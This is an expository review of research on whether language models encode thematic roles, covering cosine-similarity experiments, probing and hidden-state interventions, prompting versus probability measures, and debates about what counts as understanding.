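The agent depends on the product of the two scores, and no weighted sum of them gives the right answer in all four rows. A network can detect a passive largely from "was" and "by", but it has to combine voice with word order to find the agent. From Lampinen and colleagues' findings, we would expect form to be more prominent than roles, even in a model that had learned both well. Their networks were not language models learning from text, so this is only an analogy, and nobody has tested whether complexity explains the similarity results.

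Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) illustrate how little a role swap can change a word's hidden state in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. In Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, they compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". They also compared words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank" in sentences about rivers and money. The table gives the median cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine.

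| Layers | Same word, sentence reordered | Same word, different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| Middle | 0.223 | 0.546 |
| Late | 0.190 | 0.482 |

A change of meaning moved the word's representation about two and a half to four times as far as reordering the sentence did. But the reordered sentences were only a control for word position, and they are a poor measure of roles. A left-to-right model like Llama has no information about the chase when it processes "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse". Part of the distance must come from how many words precede "cat". The cosines are also raw, so a few large units can dominate them.

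### Changing the hidden states and watching the output

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers alter a hidden state while the model runs and check whether the output changes as expected.

The main experiment by Scott and colleagues shows that swapping hidden states can affect a model's output more in layers where the states are more alike. They took pairs of sentences in which the same word had different meanings and swapped the word's hidden states between them. In Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the median distance between the two states fell from 0.63 in the middle layers to 0.42 in the late ones. About two thirds of the model's ten most likely next words matched those for the other sentence after a swap in the middle layers, compared with about 95% after a swap in the late layers.

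Some of this is unavoidable, because the model computes its prediction from the last token's hidden state, and replacing that state near the end of the network leaves little else to influence the result. Still, it shows that the distance can fall without the effect on the output falling too. These word pairs can't show whether the same holds when "tiger" and "panther" change roles.

Zhang and McCoy tested roles more directly. They gave models a text such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "actor". They then replaced one hidden state with the corresponding one from a text about a linguist who sees the student. This shifted the answer towards "linguist" when they replaced the state at the subject of the first sentence in early layers, or at the last token in late layers.

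The right answer is the agent of the first sentence, but it is also the person the second sentence hasn't mentioned. A model could therefore continue the text correctly without representing who saw whom. The intervention changes who the agent is but always leaves the student as the patient. Exchanging the two people's roles would be a stricter test.

McCoy and colleagues report editing a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" modified the object instead of the subject. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The edit changed the sentence's structure while keeping its words, as a test of roles requires, but it did not change who helped whom.

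Models may not need to keep all of a sentence's roles in one place if they can look them up when a question requires them. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models short lists of facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" followed by "Freya eats the amaranth", and asked about one of them. Zhou subtracted the hidden state after a question about the first fact from the hidden state after a question about the second, and averaged this difference over many other lists. Adding the resulting vector to the state after a question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth".

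With four facts per list, such vectors produced the intended answer in 84.1% of cases in a Qwen model, 53.9% in a Gemma model and 36.2% in a Llama model. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. So the state after the question seems to hold the relevant fact's position in the list, while the model seems to take the content from the fact itself. For facts such as "Alice loves Bob", the state also depended on whether the question asked who loves or who is loved. The fact and the role asked about together explained 65% to 82% of the variation among states in new examples.

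The vectors change which fact the model retrieves, but not who loves whom in that fact. Still, this kind of look-up suggests why the similarity between the representations of two full stops might depend little on roles. As long as the earlier tokens are available, the representation at the full stop needn't give much weight to every detail that might be needed to answer a later question.

Removing role information has given mixed results. In their small models, Griffiths and Musolesi identified units whose activity was related to agents and set those units' weights to zero. They then trained the models to answer the role questions and scored only the answers that were agents. The scores fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones.

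They suggest that the units interfere with one another in larger models. The evidence for use is weak in any case, because the models could have learned new ways of finding agents after the removal. The results also come from single training runs with very low scores, although the general trend recurred in repeated runs on GPT-2 and another model family.

Dawlah and colleagues changed a model's hidden state without retraining the model. They asked it questions such as "Who treated someone?" and pushed the hidden state along a direction fitted to make "doctor" the more likely answer. In the smaller Gemma model, the push multiplied the odds of the expected answer by about 2.6, and a push the other way divided them by about 2.7. But if the push changed the roles, its effect should depend on whether the doctor was originally the agent or the patient. On that measure, it had no more effect than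 a similar push for a person who wasn't in the sentence.

The edit had made a name more likely without changing who the model treated as the agent. This failure doesn't show that role information is unused, because the edits may have been too weak. A separate check on the editing method, which should have turned one person into another, had almost no effect in any of the three models.

Removing part of the hidden state worked better in the larger Gemma model. At the person's token, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active directions from a set in which each direction makes a particular word more likely. Accuracy on the role questions fell from 0.990 to 0.740. Removing ten random directions did almost no role-specific damage, and the model could still tell which person matched a professional description, with an accuracy of 0.920. The result held for three ways of finding the directions.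 In the other two models, they could not attribute any damage from the removal specifically to roles.

This is the most direct evidence that a model's answers about agents depend on a particular part of its hidden states, though the larger Gemma model was also the only instruction-tuned model. The same removal at the last token left accuracy unchanged at 0.991. The directions removed there contained little role information, so the model may still have used the rest of that hidden state.

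## What agreement and disagreement show about understanding

People rate "the author was saved by the lawyer" as closer to "the lawyer saved the author" than "the author saved the lawyer" is. In the four models that Denning and colleagues tested, the cosines point the other way. It is tempting to conclude that these models don't understand the sentences, but that conclusion needs four premises:

1. People's ratings reflect their grasp of who did what to whom.
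2. The cosine between the chosen hidden states reflects how the model represents what the sentences mean.
3. A system that understands sentences must give roles about as much weight in overall similarity as people do.
4. The model gives roles much less weight than that.

If all four premises hold, the model doesn't understand the sentences. A weaker conclusion is that roles shape the model's representations less than they shape people's judgments. This conclusion doesn't depend on the third premise, which is about what understanding requires.

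Denning and colleagues test whether models understand sentences in the minimal sense of representing who did what to whom. They conclude only that models can extract this information, but that it influences the models' representations more weakly than it influences people. They suggest that word prediction is enough for learning what thematic roles are, but perhaps not for representing them as people do.

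In the paper that introduced STS3k, Fodor and colleagues come closer to the strong conclusion. They write that transformers "fundamentally failed at the task of representing sentence meaning" in a way that respects established principles of psychology and linguistics, though they add that such models can still be useful. Their later brain study is more cautious. After a reviewer asked them to soften statements that made transformers sound generally inferior, they stressed that their results do not show that transformers fail to represent roles.

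### What the ratings show about the raters

In the experiment with sentences about giving, almost three in ten participants didn't rate the same-role pair as more alike. They may have been thinking about wording or emphasis, so their ratings don't show that they can't understand "the woman was given the milk by the man".

Ratings are better evidence that people noticed a difference in meaning than that they missed it. In the experiment with the lawyer and the author, the role-swapped sentence shares every word with the original and the passive doesn't, so a group that rates the passive as closer must have noticed the roles. Rating the role swap as closer wouldn't show that a group missed them, because it may have noticed the roles but cared more about wording.

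The first premise is safe to accept for Denning and colleagues' participants as a group, because they rated the passive as closer than the role swap. But the same reasoning applies to models. Placing the passive closer would be good evidence that a model represents roles, while placing the role swap closer is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### What the cosine shows about the model

A reviewer of the brain study raised a general objection to judging models by the similarities between their representations. A low correlation with brain responses doesn't imply that a transformer fails to encode sentence structure. Its representations have many dimensions and may also reflect context and other aspects of meaning, which the study's contrasts don't cover. The reviewer added that a simple classifier trained on the embeddings would be a more direct test of whether transformers represent syntax.

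Fodor and colleagues agreed that their correlations can't show that a model lacks information, but replied that they were asking whether sentences that evoke similar brain activity also have similar representations in the model. A classifier can't answer that, because it may identify a sentence's agent from the model's representations even when their overall geometry is nothing like the brain's. The reply is sound, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the model and the brain organize sentences differently.

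Some critics infer from a model's poor reasoning that it can't process language. Denning and colleagues compare this to inferring that someone who fails to copy a picture never saw it properly. The analogy also applies to their own test, because overall similarity is a step beyond working out the roles, and a model can encode the roles without making them prominent enough to affect the cosine.

How much the cosine matters depends on whether a system uses it. A search program built on a sentence-embedding model ranks documents by similarity. If someone searches for reports of a tiger punching a panther and gets reports of a panther punching a tiger, the high cosine between role-swapped sentences has caused an error. A general language model doesn't compare the hidden states at the full stops of two separate sentences this way when it writes text. Its attention heads do compare tokens, but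 only after learned weights have transformed the hidden states, and those weights can amplify some information and suppress the rest. The second premise is therefore plausible for embedding models, which are trained to produce meaningful cosines, but much more doubtful for the models that Denning and colleagues tested.

Fodor and colleagues defend similarity as a test because it is central to how people draw analogies and form categories. This would be a good reason to care about cosine similarities in a general model if the model also generalised more readily between sentences with closer representations. The similarity experiments don't establish that it does.

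### How much weight roles should have

Understanding sentences does not seem to require weighting their features in any particular way when judging similarity. A proofreader who sorts sentences into actives and passives puts "the tiger punched the panther" with "the panther punched the tiger", and understands both. The participants who arranged German sentences for Arana and colleagues gave roles almost no weight, because the verbs differed so much more. Presumably they still knew whether the paramedic had praised the electrician or the reverse.

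The premise also rules out systems that are more sensitive to roles than people are. In the brain study, VerbNet-CN, which compares sentences role by role, gave rearranged sentences lower similarities than the human raters did. Nobody would take this to mean that it understood the sentences less well than the raters did.

Fodor and colleagues offer a deeper reason to expect sensitivity to roles: the principle of compositionality. Roughly, the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they combine. This explains why people can understand "man bites dog" without having heard of such an event, and why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can understand "Mary loves John". But these abilities only require telling the two sentences apart. A network can do that even when its representations of them have a cosine of 0.98, if the rest of the network can pick up the difference.

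Denning and colleagues hold that a good model of human language processing should weight roles as people do. This is a reasonable standard for a scientific model of people, but a system could fail to meet it and still understand sentences, so the standard doesn't support the strong conclusion.

### How firmly the models failed

The fourth premise is fairly secure for the four models in the original experiment, although they had a few successes with the sentences about giving. It is much less secure for models in general, since the embedding models that Li and colleagues tested got most role swaps right, though against easier distractors. The premise therefore has to be checked for each model.

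### Asking people and reading off models

Denning and colleagues acknowledge that they in effect "prompted" the participants but read the models' internal states directly. The table adds the two comparisons missing from their experiment, using the brain study's results for the 918 pairs with shared vocabulary.

| | Asked to judge similarity | Internal activity compared |
|---|---|---|
| People | The passive is closer than the role swap | On the 918 pairs, similarity of brain responses has almost no correlation with the ratings |
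| Models | On the 918 pairs, GPT-4's ratings correlate at 0.838 with people's | The role swap is closer than the passive in four models |

Denning and colleagues compare people's ratings with models' internal activity, so the mismatch could come from the difference between tasks as well as from the difference between people and models. Researchers who asked both people and a model to rate sentence similarity found that their answers agreed well. Similarities measured from people's brain activity didn't match the ratings either.

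The result for people is a serious problem for the strong conclusion. Each of the 30 people whose scanner data Fodor and colleagues analysed had answered at least 70% of the four-option comprehension questions correctly. If a mismatch between internal similarities and ratings were enough to show a lack of understanding, we would have to conclude that these people didn't understand what they read.

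The comparison between models and brains is inexact, because the cosine between hidden states and the cosine between patterns of blood flow are different measurements, and one may be a better guide to meaning than the other. The brain result shows that internal similarities can differ from ratings even in readers who understand the sentences, but it doesn't show that the models understand anything.

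Denning and colleagues point out that earlier imaging studies used similar linear classifiers to find information about roles in people's brain activity. This is good evidence that the brain encodes roles. But it is comparable to the models' classifier results and doesn't show whether roles dominate the overall similarity of brain responses.

### Prompts, probabilities and hidden states

Asking the models for ratings too would be one way to even out the comparison. Denning and colleagues chose not to, because a prompt adds demands and because they think internal representations are closer to a model's competence. In linguistics, competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion, so a tired speaker can make a grammatical mistake despite knowing the rule.

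The participants faced some of the same demands. They had to interpret the word "similar", decide what the slider measured and keep two sentences in mind. Denning and colleagues did not use the word "agent" with them, though, and a researcher could avoid it with a model too by giving the model the participants' instructions, much as Fodor and colleagues did with GPT-4.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) provides the main evidence for distrusting prompts. It compares two ways of finding out what a model has learned. The direct way is to feed the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The other is to put the same words in a question about which word is most likely to come next. If prompting revealed the model's predictions perfectly, the two methods would give the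 same result.

They tried both methods on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks were:

- predicting the last word of a sentence, in 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items
- choosing the more plausible ending in 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview"
- judging the grammar of sentences one at a time, using 735 pairs in which only one sentence is correct
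- choosing the better sentence when both members of such a pair are in the prompt

The direct method nearly always did best. The two methods agreed less on individual items as the task and the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure under prompting isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

Their result is a reason not to rely on wrong answers, but it doesn't support relying on cosines instead. Their direct measure is the probability of text, which training adjusts and which determines what the model writes. Neither is true of the cosine between the hidden states at two full stops. For roles, a similar direct measure would be to give the model "The tiger punched the panther. The one who got hurt was the" and compare the probabilities of "panther" and "tiger". This needs no instructions or technical terms and assumes nothing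 about the geometry of hidden states.

Hu and Levy suggest that competence lies in the probabilities a model assigns to text, while Denning and colleagues look for something close to it in the hidden states. The linguist Roni Katzir, whose argument Hu and Levy discuss, rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He argues that people who misread a sentence can often recover if they have more time, but more time doesn't help a language model, so its mistakes are failures of competence. His argument is less convincing for models that reason in writing before they answer. Hu and Levy note that worked examples or a written chain of reasoning can correct a model's errors.

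Later work suggests the case against prompting is weaker for larger models. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, reports that earlier studies found the gap between the two methods shrinking as models improved, and that in one study of large models prompting did slightly better. Pasternak then tested whether 17 models understood emphasis. The models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had 600 million to 35 billion parameters. When someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd.

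All 17 models gave the better sentence a higher probability more often than chance. Small models did worse when asked to choose between the sentences, as Hu and Levy would expect, but the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked to choose. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write emphasis without a reason, so its low probability obscures their ability to judge where it belongs. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasised word with random symbols instead of capitals or italics. Accuracy fell under both methods, but the proportional drop was larger for probabilities than for direct choices.

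A direct measurement can therefore also underestimate a model if something irrelevant affects the measured quantity. Cosines have a similar problem, because wording can hide information about roles. Pasternak compares probabilities to producing language and prompting to comprehending it, and doesn't treat either method as the true test.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scalar inference, the step from "some" to "not all", and also found higher scores with prompts for nearly all its models. However, the score was the share of items to which a model answered "true", so a general tendency to say "true" would raise it. The more useful finding is that scores from the two methods were sometimes uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so switching methods can change how models rank as well as how high they score.

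### When a model gives the right answers

GPT-4's role labels, like its similarity ratings, suggest that models can use roles when asked. On STS3k, VerbNet-CN's similarities based on GPT-4's labels correlated at 0.92 with those based on the dedicated parser's labels. However, the prompt used a loose notion of a role. Its one worked example gave "food" as the agent of "Food is what people and animals reluctantly eat on Thursdays", although food doesn't do anything in that sentence.

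In one of Zhou's experiments, every model correctly answered all the questions in a small calibration set, such as "What does Ruby eat?" Some questions were based on facts in the active voice and others on facts in the passive, such as "The tuna is eaten by Ruby". But tuna don't eat people, so a model could answer correctly without using the grammar.

Controlled sentences can rule out most such shortcuts. The larger Gemma 3 model answered 99% of Dawlah and colleagues' role questions correctly, which it could not have done using plausibility or noun order alone. This is strong evidence that the model can work out who treated whom, regardless of the cosines between its hidden states.

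These results don't refute the weaker conclusion, because they come from different models. Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4's hidden states to check whether they have the same weakness as Llama 2's. The most informative experiment would use a single open model and collect its ratings of the tiger sentences, its next-word probabilities and the cosines between its representations. If the ratings and probabilities reflected the roles but the cosines didn't, the mismatch would come from the choice of measurement rather than the model's understanding of the sentences.

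### Accounts of understanding

How to interpret a mismatch also depends on what understanding is. According to *Large Language Models* (2023), Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish mastery of linguistic form from meaning, which lies outside language. Critics who make this distinction hold that text alone can't connect words to experience. A mismatch wouldn't surprise them, but a perfect match wouldn't change their minds either, because the similarity test can't show whether a model has made that connection. A model could place every passive sentence next to its active version and always identify the puncher without having anything that links "punch" to a fist.

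In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald et al. (2023) distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. They base this distinction on evidence that the two rely on different mechanisms in the human brain. For example, people with aphasia, a language impairment, may still solve logic puzzles or compose music despite limited formal competence. Mahowald et al. found that the models of the time had surprisingly good formal competence but inconsistent functional competence.

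Denning and colleagues build on this division (Idan Blank co-wrote both papers). They argue that critics who fault models for poor logic or common sense are testing thought, which even in people is separate from language. Working out roles is a fairer test, because in the brain it relies heavily on the network that specialises in language. On this view, failing to work out roles is stronger evidence against a model's understanding of language than failing a logic puzzle. However, BERT's role-sensitive attention head suggests that the model has the relevant linguistic ability, even if its sentence representations make little use of it.

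It isn't obvious whether roles belong to formal or functional competence. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts word meanings and the structure of sounds, words and sentences as formal competence. Identifying an agent draws on syntax and the verb's meaning, but the result is a fact about an event. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) questions the division, arguing that even if adults use different brain mechanisms for language and thought, the two need not have developed separately, and language may influence thought in ways that tests of people with aphasia don't cover. If that is right, Denning and colleagues have less reason to separate roles from common sense, though their measurements are unaffected.

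Other accounts judge understanding by use, and *Large Language Models* argues for a pragmatic perspective of this kind. Someone who understands "the tiger punched the panther" can say which animal was probably hurt, translate the sentence, or notice that a later sentence contradicts it. If a chatbot does all this reliably, an odd cosine between the representations of two full stops would be very weak evidence that it doesn't understand. The same cosine would be strong evidence against the search program that returns the wrong reports, because what that program does with sentences is rank them by cosine.

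This difference also explains an old dispute about similarity ratings. Critics complain that a model's score on such ratings doesn't reliably predict how well it does in applied tasks. Fodor and colleagues reply that many tasks depend on only some aspects of a sentence. Judging whether a film review is favourable, for example, rarely requires its overall meaning. They also want to examine the representations themselves, because a model can do well in a task by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. The complaint will trouble anyone who judges understanding by use more than it troubles Fodor and colleagues, but a model also fails by that standard if the patterns it exploits stop working on new sentences.

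### When ratings and cosines agree

A close match with people's ratings also doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands the sentences. The clearest example is VerbNet-CN, which matched people's ratings of the 918 pairs better than the transformers did, but nobody would say that its weighted average of cosines amounts to understanding.

Model representations can also match human ratings well because of word content, as on older benchmarks, or because the model was trained on the ratings, as SentBERT was. If a model improves after grammatical information is added, the improvement may not come from that information. Fodor and colleagues cite work in which transformers given entirely uninformative parse graphs still improved on some benchmarks.

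Studies that compare models with brain activity have had a similar problem. According to Fodor and colleagues, some found that untrained transformers could predict brain responses well. Others found that the match fell only modestly when they shuffled the words of each sentence, which destroys most of its structure. An analysis with better controls found that fixed word vectors and the rate at which words appeared accounted for most of what the transformers could explain.

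A match is good evidence that a model's similarities reflect roles only if it survives checks like these:

| Other possible source of the match | Check |
|---|---|
| Shared words | Use pairs with equal overlap, or pairs in which overlap favours the wrong answer |
| Length or noun order | Compare clefts with the same words and the same order of participants but opposite roles |
| A mixture of easy and hard pairs | Calculate the correlation separately for each kind of pair |
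| Training on ratings | Test kinds of pair that were absent from the training data |
| The design of the network | Run the same network with random weights |
| Roles from another program | Give the model nothing but the sentences |

Griffiths and Musolesi used the check with random weights when they looked for role information in small models. Similarity studies could report the same comparison.

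If a new model placed the passive closer than the role swap in the original comparison, neither shared words nor noun order could explain the result. Researchers could then usefully vary the verbs and constructions, and alter the model's role information to see whether the similarities changed as expected.

Even a match that passed every check would only show that roles such as agent and patient strongly influence the model's similarities. It wouldn't show that the model can use those roles to answer a question, draw an inference or follow an instruction, since a system could group sentences perfectly by role without being able to do any of these things.

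### Which models the results cover

The four models that Denning and colleagues compared date from 2018 to 2023. The networks in the STS3k study range from InferSent (2017) to OpenAI's embeddings, for which the paper cites work from 2022. The brain study adds Llama 3 and GPT-4. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

The evidence on whether newer or larger models do better is mixed. Denning and colleagues saw no improvement with size among their four models, but these models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Fodor and colleagues found that newer models tended to do better. They measured how far each model's correlation with the ratings fell from the ordinary pairs to the adversarial ones. The drop was about 0.92 for InferSent and 0.71 for OpenAI's embeddings. But it was only 0.37 for DefSent, from 2021, so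 a model's training method may matter more than its age.

Denning and colleagues say that language models may be capable of more human-like representations. Other designs or training texts might produce them, and models that learn from human feedback may process roles differently. It would therefore be a mistake to cite their experiment as evidence that current chatbots can't tell who did what to whom. But current models might still fail the similarity test even though they answer questions well, since a model can answer correctly even if the cosine similarities between its representations mostly reflect wording.

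Anyone with enough computing power can run the test on a model with public weights. Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of many commercial models, and they may not be able to get probabilities either. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models. With such a model, researchers outside the company have to rely on asking it questions.
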